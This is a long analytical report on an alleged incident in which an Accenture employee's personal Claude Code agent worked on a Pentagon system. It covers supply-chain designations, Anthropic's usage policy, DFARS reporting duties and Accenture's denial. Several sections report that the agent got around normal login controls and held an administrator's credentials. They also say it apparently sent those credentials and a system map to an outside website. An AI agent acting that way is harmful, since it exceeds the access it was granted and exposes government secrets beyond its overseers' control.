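On timing alone, Le Recul may well be right. A two-month run that began on 1 January would have ended around 1 March, two days before the formal designations, and almost any later start would have overlapped with them. The main way to avoid an overlap is if the run began in late 2025, which is possible if "earlier this year" refers only to the discovery. Any overlap would most likely be with the Section 4713 designation, because the other was in force for only about a month.

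The bigger difficulty is how far either designation reached. Hegseth's announcement covered all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Justice Department took a much narrower position when it defended the Section 3252 designation in court. Its lawyers said that a defence contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software, even for a national security system. They said the Pentagon could forbid this, but only through some other instruction.

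That statement nearly describes what the Accenture employee reportedly did. But a personal subscription may not be the kind of general licence the lawyers had in mind, and they were discussing only one of the two statutes. No comparable statement about Section 4713 has surfaced. Wiley Connect noted that, as of early April, the government had issued no order excluding Anthropic's products under the supply-chain law behind that designation.

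Press accounts have described the label's reach more broadly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. On 3 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its industrial base. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said the reference to the industrial base needed explaining. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) pointed out that Lin had just struck down Hegseth's order to contractors.

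The department itself was slow to stop using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way. The Korean news site 아이뉴스24, relaying a BBC report, wrote on 6 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products after missing an end-of-August target. WIRED's remark that Claude is "currently" barred was therefore accurate in late October, but the department was still running Claude on some of its own systems for most of the period when the agent could have been active.

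For these reasons, nobody can show from the public record that the designation prohibited the employee's use of Claude Code. The case against that use doesn't depend on the designation, because the account was personal and CUI requires an approved service.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

FedScoop cites press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model after the department had designated the company a risk. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency could no longer use it.

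In this case the product was doubtful, because the NSA's own parent department had placed the maker of Mythos under a designation. The account looks much sounder. Parts of the agency lost access, which suggests an arrangement between organisations rather than intelligence officers using personal subscriptions. An agency with such an arrangement can negotiate what the supplier keeps, monitor how its staff use the model and withdraw access centrally. No public report describes what data the NSA gave Mythos or what it let the model do, so the last two questions remain open.

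The comparison is imperfect because the NSA apparently decided as an institution to use Claude, while the Accenture employee reportedly acted alone. But it shows why "Claude was banned" explains little. The NSA could use a designated supplier's model with official support, and the Accenture employee's personal account would have been a problem with any company's model.

### What the employee could have used instead

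GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's main approved route to commercial AI models. The department announced it in December 2025 for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors, so an Accenture employee on a Pentagon assignment may have qualified to use it. Google's Gemini was the first model available. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data.

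If the agent ran before September, Gemini was probably the only one of the three available. It would have passed the product and account questions and, for most CUI, the data question. But it might not have done what the employee wanted. Pentagon officials describe the military version of ChatGPT as centred on chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features to come. A chat tool could have written a script to set up a server, but the employee would still have had to run it by hand.

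No account of the case mentions an approved coding agent that the employee could have used on this system. If there was none, the temptation to use a personal one is understandable, but using one still would not have been allowed.

Conventional automation could have done part of the work. The September instruction describes a catalogue of authorised development platforms, cloud services and reusable server definitions that teams can use to set up approved environments on demand. A developer can start a server from a ready-made definition with little typing and no AI. The instruction's stated aim is "to make the secure path the easy path". Nobody has reported which of these services the employee's team had.

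Accenture itself might have provided Claude. Le Recul describes the firm as Anthropic's partner in the AI company's largest deployment, so some Accenture staff presumably have company-managed accounts. A managed account would have given Accenture a contract with Anthropic and some control over the agent's settings, but only the government could have permitted the firm to send the Pentagon's data to Anthropic or to let an agent act as an administrator on a government system.

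The instruction allows exceptions, but one of the department's organisations must request them through a formal process. No account mentions a request for this agent.

### Anthropic's response

When WIRED asked Anthropic about the case, the company pointed to its usage policy. Bot Mutiny quotes two of the prohibitions Anthropic cited. They forbid using Anthropic's products to "interfere with the operation of military bases and related infrastructure" and bypassing security controls, such as authentication systems or monitoring tools, "without authorization".

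The first prohibition is a poor fit. The employee reportedly wanted to write code and start servers for the Pentagon, not interfere with its operations, although a leak could have that effect. The second prohibition is closer, because WIRED's source said the agent got around the normal login controls. Anthropic's policy lists it alongside bans on malware, denial-of-service attacks and hidden remote-access tools, so it seems to be aimed mainly at hacking, though its wording doesn't require a malicious purpose.

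Whether the employee broke the rule depends on the words "without authorization". The policy permits security research and testing on systems that the user owns or operates, or with the system owner's permission. Setting up servers is not security research, but the exception shows that the system owner's permission counts. An administrator may be allowed to create a long-lasting access key for a program, and using one would then not bypass any security control. If the system's rules required a smart card for every session, giving an agent a way around it would clearly violate the policy.

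According to press accounts of Anthropic's response, the company neither confirmed nor denied that the account existed, and did not say whether it had closed the account or found the sessions in its records. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Nobody has reported that this agent triggered them, and there may have been little to detect, since an administrator asking for help with servers looks like any other customer.

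Anthropic placed the responsibility on the user by citing the policy. That is reasonable, because the company can't know what permission each customer has from an employer or a government. But the policy is between Anthropic and the account holder, so complying with it would not have made the use lawful or acceptable to the Pentagon. Only the officials responsible for the system could have authorised the agent to work there, and the department has not said whether any of them did.

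## Whether it had to be reported within 72 hours

According to WIRED, Defense Department employees and federal contractors must report any cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and Accenture at first told the government nothing. But the document WIRED reportedly cited for the deadline appears to have been only a proposal. An older clause in defence contracts does set a 72-hour limit, but whether it applied to this incident depends mostly on who ran the system.

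### The June 2026 document

According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED's source for the deadline was a June 2026 document in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. The document concerned the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rules agencies follow when buying goods and services.

Two documents from that month fit the description. On 23 June, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the FAR Council (the White House's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA) issued four proposed rules. One would set common requirements for protecting CUI and reporting incidents that involve it. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), a companion notice on paperwork, followed two days later and describes what would change under the proposed rule "if finalized". WIRED could have cited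 either document, but neither was binding yet.

The proposal matters most to companies that work for civilian agencies. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that such duties have traditionally applied to defence contractors and would now extend to civilian ones. The council's first version, from January 2025, would have given contractors eight hours to report. The June version would give them 72 hours and let them add to a report later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026).

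Comments on the proposal closed on 23 July. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the council was still issuing proposals for other parts of the regulation in September. A final rule later in the autumn would almost certainly have come too late for this case, because new clauses normally apply to contracts awarded after they take effect.

The rule might not have covered this case anyway. According to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes New FAR CUI Rule* (2025), the January 2025 version did not require contractors to report incidents on federal information systems, and each agency's guidance governed incidents at facilities the government controls. If the June version kept those limits, its reporting requirement would not apply to a system the Pentagon runs.

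### The clause already in force

The 72-hour limit that could have bound Accenture comes from *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a clause in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. The clause binds a company only through a contract, but contracting officers must include it in every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products. Nobody has published Accenture's contract. It probably included the clause, because an assignment to write software for a government system would not normally fit the exception.

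The limit was 72 hours throughout the period when the agent could have been running, so the missing dates matter less here than they do for the rules on AI tools. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a memo to the Pentagon's buyers, rearranged the surrounding rules from 1 February 2026 but kept the clause's May 2024 wording. A July revision from the same office suspended the next phase of a security certification programme for contractors but still required them to meet the clause's baseline.

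The clause depends on a few definitions, some of them much broader than everyday usage.

| Term | Meaning in the clause | What it means for this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber incident | Actions through computer networks that result in a compromise, or in an actual or potential adverse effect on a system or its information | An incident needs no hacker and no proven harm |
| Compromise | Disclosure to unauthorised people, or a breach of a system's security policy in which disclosure, loss or copying may have occurred | Accidents count |
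| Covered defense information | Controlled technical information and other CUI that the department supplied for the contract, or that the contractor handled in carrying it out | The system reportedly held CUI |
| Covered contractor information system | An unclassified system that is "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" and handles covered defense information | The answer turns on who ran the system |
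| Rapidly report | Report within 72 hours of discovery | Time before discovery does not count |

A contractor that discovers a qualifying incident has to do several things:

- Review which computers, servers, data and user accounts the incident compromised, including on other parts of its own network.
- Report to the Pentagon through an online portal called DIBnet, which requires a digital certificate that the department has approved.
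- Send any malicious software it has isolated to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
- Keep complete copies of the affected systems, along with relevant monitoring and network records, for at least 90 days after the report.
- Give the department further information or equipment for forensic analysis if it asks.

The same event triggers both the review and the report, and the clause doesn't allow a company to delay the report until the review is finished. A contractor that spends three weeks establishing exactly what leaked before it files misses the 72-hour deadline.

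To show that Accenture broke the clause, a critic would have to establish that:

1. The event was a cyber incident as the clause defines it.
2. The duty covered this contract and this system.
3. Accenture had discovered the event.
4. 72 hours then passed without a report.

### Whether the event was a cyber incident

If the events happened as WIRED described them, they almost certainly qualify. Sending an administrator's passwords to an outside website discloses them to unauthorized people, and the definition covers unintentional disclosure as well as theft.

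The definition would probably be met even if the agent had never contacted the website. In normal use, a personal Claude Code account on a Pentagon system would have sent material from that system to Anthropic. Unless somebody had approved this, it would have been a breach of security policy in which disclosure "may have occurred", which is all the clause requires. So a critic can rely on the reported connection, which is better supported than the reported transfer.

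Matt Triner, the IT consultant, reached the same conclusion without going into the definitions. According to Bot Mutiny, Triner told WIRED that such an event was "absolutely one that would need to be reported." Triner's firm faces similar decisions, so this is a useful view from inside the industry. But it's unclear from the accounts which rule Triner had in mind, or whether the answer would change if the government ran the system. And if the allegations were unfounded, as Accenture says, there may have been nothing to report.

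### Whether the clause reached a Pentagon system

The claim that the incident had to be reported within 72 hours is the weakest part of the case. A contractor must report an incident that affects a covered contractor information system "or the covered defense information residing ...". The word "therein" limits this to information on the contractor's systems, so a leak of CUI from another computer does not trigger the duty. The only other trigger is an incident that affects a contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support". That phrase refers to designated airlift, sealift, transport and logistics work, which does not seem to include a coding platform for intelligence agencies.

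The limit is deliberate, since the department amended the definition to make clear that it meant unclassified systems owned, or operated by or for, a contractor (Federal Register, 2016). According to Pentagon guidance quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *DoD Clarifies DFARS Cybersecurity Requirements* (2017), the protections depend on the type of system as well as the type of information. The same document can therefore come under different rules on an Accenture server and on a government one.

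NIPRNet belongs to the Pentagon, but the system on it could have been run in more than one way.

| Arrangement | Whether the clause would apply |
| --- | --- |
| The government ran the system, and the employee used a government computer | Probably not |
| Accenture ran the system for the government | Probably, because a contractor operated it |
| The government ran the system, but Claude Code was on an Accenture laptop | Possibly, through the laptop |

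The second arrangement is common, and the clause allows for it. One of its paragraphs sets security requirements for covered contractor systems that are part of a service "operated on behalf of the Government". That paragraph would make little sense if a system stopped being a contractor's when the contractor ran it for an agency. If Accenture's team administered the platform day to day, the company would struggle to argue that the clause didn't apply.

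Suppose Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, downloads a settings file marked as CUI to a company laptop, and the agent sends the file to an outside service. Dana's employer owns the laptop, which stores covered defense information, so the leak affects information on a covered system. The employer has to report it, even though the file describes a Pentagon server. If Dana had done the same work on a government computer, and the file had never been on the employer's equipment, the clause would probably not apply.

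Several intelligence agencies reportedly used the system, which suggests that the government owned it but doesn't show who operated it or whose computer the agent was on.

If the clause did not apply, Accenture could still have had to tell somebody. The clause expressly leaves other reporting duties in place, and there are several candidates:

- **The contract itself.** For systems that a contractor runs for the government, other than cloud services, the clause refers to security requirements elsewhere in the contract. Those may have their own reporting terms.
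- **The cloud clause.** A separate clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, requires companies that provide cloud services to the Pentagon to report cyber incidents in those services, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026). The employee was reportedly starting cloud servers, but the duty would fall on Accenture only if it was supplying the cloud service, not merely using one.
- **The system's access rules.** People who get accounts on government systems usually have to agree to report security problems to the office in charge. The deadline can be much shorter than 72 hours.

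Pentagon contracts also include a disclosure clause, 252.204-7000, when the contractor will handle unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. The clause forbids the contractor to release such information outside the company without the contracting officer's written approval, which the contractor should request at least ten business days ahead. Unlike the reporting clause, it applies regardless of who owns the computer, so the reported transfer could have broken the contract even on a purely government system. But the clause sets no deadline for reporting a violation, so breaking it would not mean that Accenture reported late.

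According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED said the duty covers "any cybersecurity incident" and includes the department's own employees. That is too broad for either the proposal or the clause, which both concern contractors. Government staff report incidents under their department's internal procedures.

### When the clock started

Suppose the employee connected the agent at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June, and Accenture's security staff recognised it 60 days later, at 9 a.m. on Friday 31 July. The report would be due 72 hours after they recognised it, by 9 a.m. on Monday 3 August, because the clause makes no exception for weekends. The two months the agent had already been running would not make the report late.

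A contractor can't report what it has not found, so the two months are not a reporting breach, though they may point to poor monitoring or a broken rule on AI tools. Counting them as part of the reporting delay would blame Accenture for a period when it may have had no duty to report.

The dates change if somebody knew earlier. The clause does not define "discovery", so some of these answers are open to argument.

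| What happened, with the connection on day 0 | When the clock probably started | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture's security staff found the agent on day 60 | Day 60 | Day 63 |
| A manager learned on day 20 that the agent was sending out Pentagon data, and did nothing | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| Software raised an alert on day 20, but nobody opened it until day 60 | Day 60, though the government could argue for day 20 | Day 63 |
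| The Pentagon found the agent on day 60 and told Accenture on day 62 | Day 62 | Day 65 |

It seems more sensible to start the 72 hours when someone other than the employee, with some responsibility for the contract or its security, understood what had happened. A strict reader might say that Accenture knew from the first day, because its employee knew about the connection. But the employee presumably saw the agent as a useful tool rather than an incident, and may never have learned about the transfer. If an employee's knowledge of their own shortcut always started the clock, most companies would miss the deadline before anyone in a position to report had heard of the problem.

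凤凰网 relays the sources' complaint that Accenture staff were slow to treat the matter as urgent. The clause covers "any cyber incident", however minor, so the deadline applies even if staff think an incident is trivial. If the clause applied here, staff who knew that an unapproved agent had held an administrator's login and put the matter aside for a week would have missed the deadline. They might not have discovered an incident, though, if they had heard only that a colleague was using an AI tool.

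A slow response would also have lost evidence, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. In the June example, most of June's transcripts would have been gone before the discovery on 31 July. If staff then did nothing until the end of August, July's would be gone too. A contractor must preserve evidence from the time of discovery and keep it for at least 90 days after the report. If it filed on 3 August, it would have to keep its copies until at least 1 November.

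### Whether 72 hours passed without a report

The only evidence that Accenture stayed silent is what unnamed sources told WIRED, and the accounts of that silence are ambiguous. Bot Mutiny writes that Accenture "did not initially report the breach to the government at all", and Constantin uses similar words. "At all" suggests that Accenture never reported it, but "initially" leaves room for a later report, which could still have met the 72-hour deadline if Accenture filed it on the third day.

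The sources may not have known whether anyone had filed a report. Contractors file through a portal that requires a special certificate, so at a large company a small security or legal team probably handles it. A colleague of the employee could have seen weeks of apparent inaction without knowing that somebody elsewhere had filed. But a source at the agency that ran the system might have known that nobody had told the agency.

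Accenture says it fully complied with its obligations. The incident number that the Pentagon automatically assigns to each report would settle the matter. If Accenture was a subcontractor, it would also have had to give that number to the company above it. Neither Accenture nor the Pentagon has mentioned a number, but a company that complied might still keep it private because the reports can contain sensitive details.

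### Why a contractor might keep quiet

Triner told WIRED that contractors face conflicting demands. According to 凤凰网's account, the government wants projects finished faster and at lower cost, while a company that admits to a security incident risks losing its contracts. On the same project, those pressures could tempt an employee to automate the work and then discourage the company from disclosing what went wrong.

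Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts to protect, including nearly $605 million from the Defense Department, according to figures Bot Mutiny cites from a federal spending database.

Suppose a contractor of that size expects disclosure to cost it $6 million in lost work, about 1% of its Pentagon contracts. It expects silence to cost $60 million if the government finds out, and nothing if it doesn't. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of being found out is below 10% (6 ÷ 60). These figures are invented, but they show why a heavy penalty may not be enough when incidents are hard to detect from outside. Every colleague who knows about an incident and might talk to an inspector or a reporter raises the chance of being found out, and with it the expected cost of silence.

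The Pentagon has tried to limit the harm a contractor risks by reporting an incident. Its purchasing rules, worded almost identically in *Subpart 204.73* and the February memo, bar officials from treating a reported incident "by itself" as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. The contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied. The government must also protect business information in the report from unauthorised release.

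That protection is limited. Officials may still weigh the incident in an overall assessment, and the rule guarantees nothing about who wins the next contract. Reporting also opens the company's systems to government investigators, who may find other problems. Another pending rule would require companies bidding for federal work to state that their earlier incident reports are current, accurate and complete, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026). Regulators aimed to finish it in September 2026 but had not published the final text when the law firm wrote. The rule would make a false or outdated report riskier, though it might also remind officials of a bidder's past incidents while they are choosing between bids.

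Triner was describing contractors in general, and a motive for silence doesn't show that Accenture acted on it. A company that hides an incident for fear of losing work understands that the incident is serious, but WIRED's sources described staff who did not think it was. Both could be true of different people, such as an unconcerned project team and a worried manager. But if the sources are right about the staff, the first delay probably happened more because they didn't recognise that the incident was reportable than because anyone decided to conceal it.

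## What Accenture's denial denies

According to Bot Mutiny, Accenture gave WIRED a three-sentence public answer. A spokesperson said that the company takes all concerns seriously, that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that "We fully complied with our legal and contractual obligations." This wording does not have to mean that the story is false, though most readers would take it that way. When WIRED pressed Accenture, the company did not say who had investigated, and it did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had occurred.

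Constantin summed up the reply as "Accenture denied wrongdoing". That is more exact than saying the company denied the events, because a company can admit that something happened and still deny wrongdoing.

### The statement, clause by clause

The scope of the denial depends on what "these allegations" refers to, and none of the accounts reproduces the questions WIRED sent. The investigation had finished by the time Accenture replied, so it may have begun with an employee's complaint rather than with the magazine's questions. The phrase "all concerns" would fit that, since companies often use "concerns" for problems that staff raise internally. This is a guess, but if it is right, the investigation tested the allegations as the complaint worded them, not necessarily as WIRED did.

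Suppose a colleague of Dana Reyes, the invented administrator, complains that Dana let an AI steal Pentagon passwords and that managers covered it up. The investigator finds that Dana did connect an agent, that it sent one expired key to an outside service, and that a manager told the agency the next morning. The investigator could honestly report that the allegations of theft and a cover-up had no merit. A reporter who later wrote about the agent and the key could also be accurate.

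"Thoroughly" is hard to judge without knowing what evidence the investigators had. If they began more than a month after the agent stopped, Claude Code might already have deleted its transcripts, leaving investigators to rely on network logs and the employee's memory. Even a thorough investigation can fail to find proof of a transfer that took place.

The word "independently" leaves unclear whom the investigators were independent from. Accenture's own compliance staff would be independent of the project team but not of the company. An outside law firm would be more independent, but Accenture would be its client and the firm's findings would normally stay confidential. A government inspector would be the most convincing, and Accenture would have had an obvious reason to mention being cleared by one, unless the government had asked it not to. The omission is a weak sign that the investigators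 worked for Accenture.

Accenture has used the legal phrase "without merit" about a case in which a breach did take place. In its quarterly report for the period to 31 May, Accenture (2026) describes a lawsuit over unauthorised access to the reservations database of Starwood, a hotel company that Marriott had bought. Accenture had run some of Starwood's IT infrastructure since 2009, and customers sued it for negligence. Accenture wrote, "we continue to believe the lawsuit is without merit". It was denying that it was to blame for the breach, not that the breach happened.

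When said of a lawsuit, "without merit" naturally refers to legal fault, because a lawsuit makes a legal claim. But an allegation can simply be a statement of fact, so a spokesperson who calls it meritless may well mean that it is untrue.

In the last sentence, on obligations, Accenture refers only to itself ("we") and does not mention the employee. It also doesn't say that it reported anything. The company could have complied because it filed a report on time, because no rule required one, or because there was nothing to report.

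Press officers often decline to go beyond an agreed text, so Accenture's refusal to dispute the word "incident" is not an admission. Suppose the company would refuse to discuss the word 90% of the time if something had happened and 60% of the time if nothing had. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance that something happened at 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). These figures are invented, but a modest shift like that seems about right.

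No later statement from Accenture about the case had surfaced by 6 December. Its quarterly report for the three months to 31 May describes two legal matters in detail, and neither concerns a coding agent. That reveals little, because the events may have come later. Accenture could also reasonably regard one employee's mistake as too small to tell investors about, since it took in $18.7 billion that quarter. Its first quarterly report to cover the date of WIRED's article was not yet due.

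### Three readings

If Accenture's statement is true, there are three main possibilities: nothing of the kind happened, an agent was connected but no secrets reached the website, or the events happened but no one breached a duty.

| What WIRED reported | Nothing of the kind happened | An agent connected, but no secrets reached the website | The events happened but broke no duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
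| The employee connected a personal account | Must reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| The employee gave the agent a login | Must reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| The agent appears to have sent credentials and a map to a website | Must reject | Must reject | Accepts |
| The agent ran for two months before somebody found it | Must reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| Accenture did not at first tell the government | Accepts, since there was nothing to tell | Accepts, if Accenture saw nothing reportable | Accepts, if no rule required a report or a later one was in time |
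| Accenture did not dispute that there was an incident | Must put it down to caution | Explains it | Explains it |

The first reading best fits the ordinary meaning of "without merit", and it doesn't require the sources to have lied. Anthropic (2025) announced on 9 December 2025 that Accenture would make Claude Code available to tens of thousands of its developers. A colleague might have seen the tool running under a company account, on a test copy with no Pentagon data, and assumed the worst. But this reading conflicts with nearly everything the sources said, including the detail about one particular website with a known flaw.

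On the second reading, Accenture denies only the transfer, which WIRED itself hedged with "appears". An investigator might have found a connection to the website in the logs and concluded that no password was sent over it. "No secrets" would still have to mean that none went to the website, because an agent working on the system would have sent Anthropic whatever it read. This reading also makes the statement rather misleading, because giving a personal AI account an administrator's login would be a serious matter by itself, and "without merit" would obscure that.

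On the third reading, every event in the story happened and Accenture denies only the blame. This is plausible if the reporting clause did not cover a system that the government ran, or if Accenture filed in time and WIRED's sources never heard about it. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of "legal and contractual obligations", since a contract can also restrict who may receive the government's data and how staff use their logins. Accenture might answer that it had proper rules and one employee broke them, but a company is usually responsible for what its staff do while carrying out its contracts.

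The statement could also be wrong. Investigators may have had too little evidence, or asked too narrow a question, and a spokesperson may have passed on their conclusion in good faith.

### The FBI's contractor

Two other matters involving Accenture may lead readers to guess at the missing details from the company's record. One is the breach of FBI staff data, which DiMolfetta reported the bureau blamed on a contractor's failure to apply a patch.

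*Accenture contractor removed from FBI after unpatched system led to breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the senior FBI official who confirmed the missed patch to Reuters did not name the company. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the unpatched system was Oracle PeopleSoft, which handles personnel records, and that Accenture was responsible for it. Accenture's part in the missed patch therefore rests on anonymous sources, much as in the Pentagon story.

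How the hackers got in is also less certain than the headlines suggest. The group ShinyHunters said it had used a PeopleSoft flaw. It had used a different one against mostly academic targets between May and June, before Oracle released a fix. Neither the FBI nor Reuters has said whether that was the flaw the contractor failed to repair.

Accenture told Reuters that it was proud to support the FBI and would continue to do so, but did not answer questions about the contractor or the patch. Its statement that it would continue suggests that the FBI removed a person or a team but kept the company.

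The case provides almost no evidence about whether an employee on another contract connected an AI agent, but one detail slightly favours Accenture. The company did not call the FBI story meritless, so it apparently doesn't issue that denial automatically. However, an FBI official had already confirmed the main facts, which would have made a flat denial difficult.

### The case against Danielle Hillmer

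On 9 December 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, on two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the government and two of obstructing a federal audit. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, prosecutors say she misled federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform used by the US Army and other customers.

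*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the allegations. In 2018 the Army gave the contractor, called "Company A" in the opinion, a five-year contract for a payroll, pension and benefits system. The platform needed security approvals from a government-wide programme and from the Pentagon. Prosecutors allege that Hillmer made false statements between March 2020 and November 2021 to win and keep those approvals. Official documents described protections such as multi-factor login and continuous monitoring as fully in place when, according to the government, they were not. Prosecutors also allege that an employee repeatedly warned Hillmer, and that an outside firm found more than 100 controls and requirements unmet.

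No jury has ruled on these accusations. In the latest publicly known ruling, on 17 June 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan refused Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements. AliKhan found that the indictment, a letter from prosecutors and the evidence they had handed over gave enough detail to prepare a defence. That evidence runs to more than 17 million pages, so the case could take a long time to reach trial. No trial date, plea or verdict was publicly known by early December.

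The indictment does not name Accenture. FedScoop linked the company to the case through a since-deleted LinkedIn page that appeared to be Hillmer's and had matching dates. SecurityWeek states that Hillmer worked at Accenture at the time and that the charges appear to match a matter the company disclosed to investors in 2023.

Separately from the charges against Hillmer, Accenture says in its quarterly report that its US government business, Accenture Federal Services, made a voluntary disclosure, after which the Justice Department opened a civil and criminal investigation. The department is examining whether one or more employees gave inaccurate documents to an assessor, and whether the service had all the required security controls. Accenture says it is cooperating and warns that the outcome could include penalties, lost contracts or a ban on federal work. The filing doesn't mention Hillmer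 and reports no charges against the company.

This history doesn't establish whether an employee connected an AI agent to another system in 2026, or what managers did when they found out. The alleged conduct ended in 2021 and involved paperwork for a platform the contractor sold. Critics could still cite it because, if prosecutors are right, a manager gave the government false assurances about security while a colleague objected. Defenders could note that the company went to the government voluntarily, which is the opposite of what WIRED's sources describe in the Pentagon dispute.

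### Weighing the sources against the company

Accenture has a lot to lose from admitting a security failure. DefenseScoop reported that, on top of existing federal contracts, Accenture Federal Services had recently beaten four other bidders to a five-year order worth up to $821 million to do the core integration work on the Pentagon's War Data Platform. That is more than the $605 million counted as its Pentagon contracts, probably because $821 million is a maximum and the order went through another agency, GSA. Nothing links the platform to the system in WIRED's story.

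In August, DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) cited sources who were already uneasy about how the government had handled the award, so news of leaked Pentagon passwords would have come at a bad time.

The partnership with Anthropic gives Accenture another reason to keep its answers short. The two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. According to ExecutiveBiz, they also intended to develop AI products for the public sector. A firm that sells Claude to government agencies would not want to discuss a Claude agent that may have leaked a government login. The partnership also makes it easy to believe that an Accenture developer would use Claude Code, whether or not the story is true.

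These interests would give Accenture a reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. But an outright lie would be risky, because the Justice Department is already investigating whether Accenture employees misled the government about security, and the Pentagon can check its own logs. Lawyers in that position would probably insist on a statement that was literally true. They would also want it to sound reassuring and reveal little, as Accenture's statement does.

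Accenture had much better access to the evidence than outsiders did. It could interview the employee, examine the laptop if the company owned it, and ask the project's managers what they knew. WIRED's sources may have seen only part of this evidence and may never have read the investigation's findings. If one of them made the original complaint, frustration at its rejection could lead them to exaggerate, but it could also lead an honest witness to go to the press.

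There are also reasons to believe the sources. At least one took a personal risk by talking without permission, with no obvious financial gain. They described specific events that the Pentagon or Accenture could disprove with records, but outsiders can't check the investigation Accenture cites, because its author, scope and reasoning are secret.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. 凤凰网 points to a discrepancy between the sources' claim that Accenture did not at first tell the government and the company's claim that it met its obligations, but both could be true. Accenture's public statements do not specifically deny that an agent ran on the system.

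The first reading therefore looks the least likely of the three. Accenture could have said that no employee had connected a personal AI account to a Pentagon system, but it did not. This omission is far from conclusive, because confidentiality rules might have prevented Accenture from discussing the system even to defend itself. Choosing between the other two readings is harder because it depends on whether the secrets reached the website, the claim about which WIRED was least definite.

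### Records that would settle it

Several records could separate the three readings, and most of them probably exist.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The investigation's author, date and scope | Accenture | Which allegations the investigators rejected, and for whom they worked |
| The account's login and session history | Anthropic | Whether a personal account was active, when, and from which network |
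| Logins and code changes under the employee's name | The office that runs the system | Whether an agent worked there, and for how long |
| Logs of outgoing connections | The Pentagon or Accenture, depending on whose computer it was | Whether data went to the website |
| Password changes and cancelled keys | The office that runs the system | Whether the defenders believed that credentials had leaked |
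| The contract and any incident report number | Accenture and the Pentagon | Whether a duty to report applied, and whether the company met it |

If the transcripts are gone, the password changes may be the most informative of these. Administrators who replace every key on a system in one afternoon believe somebody may have copied them, even if their employer later tells a magazine otherwise. If they only removed Claude Code and left the employee's passwords alone, they either saw no sign of a leak or missed one.

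Most of these records contain details that would help an attacker, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep them private. But Accenture could say who investigated and what question they had to answer without revealing anything about the network. Its lawyers might still object, because a company that publishes part of a confidential legal review may later have to hand over more of it in court.

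## What has followed for the Pentagon and its contractors

By 6 December 2026, no publicly known step had been tied to WIRED's report, whether an inspector general review, a congressional letter, a contract action, a new memo or guidance to contractors. A step counts as a consequence of the report only if someone who took it, or who knows why others took it, has linked it to the report. Congress and the Pentagon regularly produce new AI measures, so timing alone can't establish a link.

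There could be consequences that haven't been made public. Inspectors general don't announce every inquiry, and a contracting officer can warn a company by private letter. A suspension from government contracts would be much easier to notice, because the government publishes the names of the companies and people it excludes. The lack of public reports is therefore better evidence that Accenture can still win contracts than that nobody is investigating.

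A case involving Microsoft had clear consequences. In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping to maintain Defense Department systems through "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances who entered the engineers' instructions by hand. MeriTalk reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month to demand an explanation. Hegseth later opened an investigation, partly to learn whether the engineers had put anything in the code, and required an outside audit. In Accenture's case, officials would first have to establish whether the reported connection happened, whereas Microsoft had explained how its arrangement worked.

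### Measures that could pass for responses

Most of the measures that might seem related to the case came before WIRED's article. They could still be responses to the incident, if officials already knew about it, but nobody has said they were.

In June, Representative Jackson proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats for contractors that develop, maintain or operate its AI systems. The guidance would cover staff vetting, access controls and monitoring. It might apply to Accenture, because the company won an Army contract worth up to $480.4 million to build an AI-enabled task management platform (Edwards, 2026, *Accenture Federal Services Wins $480M Army JETMS Contract*). But under the amendment, contractors would not have to follow the guidance, which would be meant mainly to protect the AI systems rather than the networks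 that an agent connects to.

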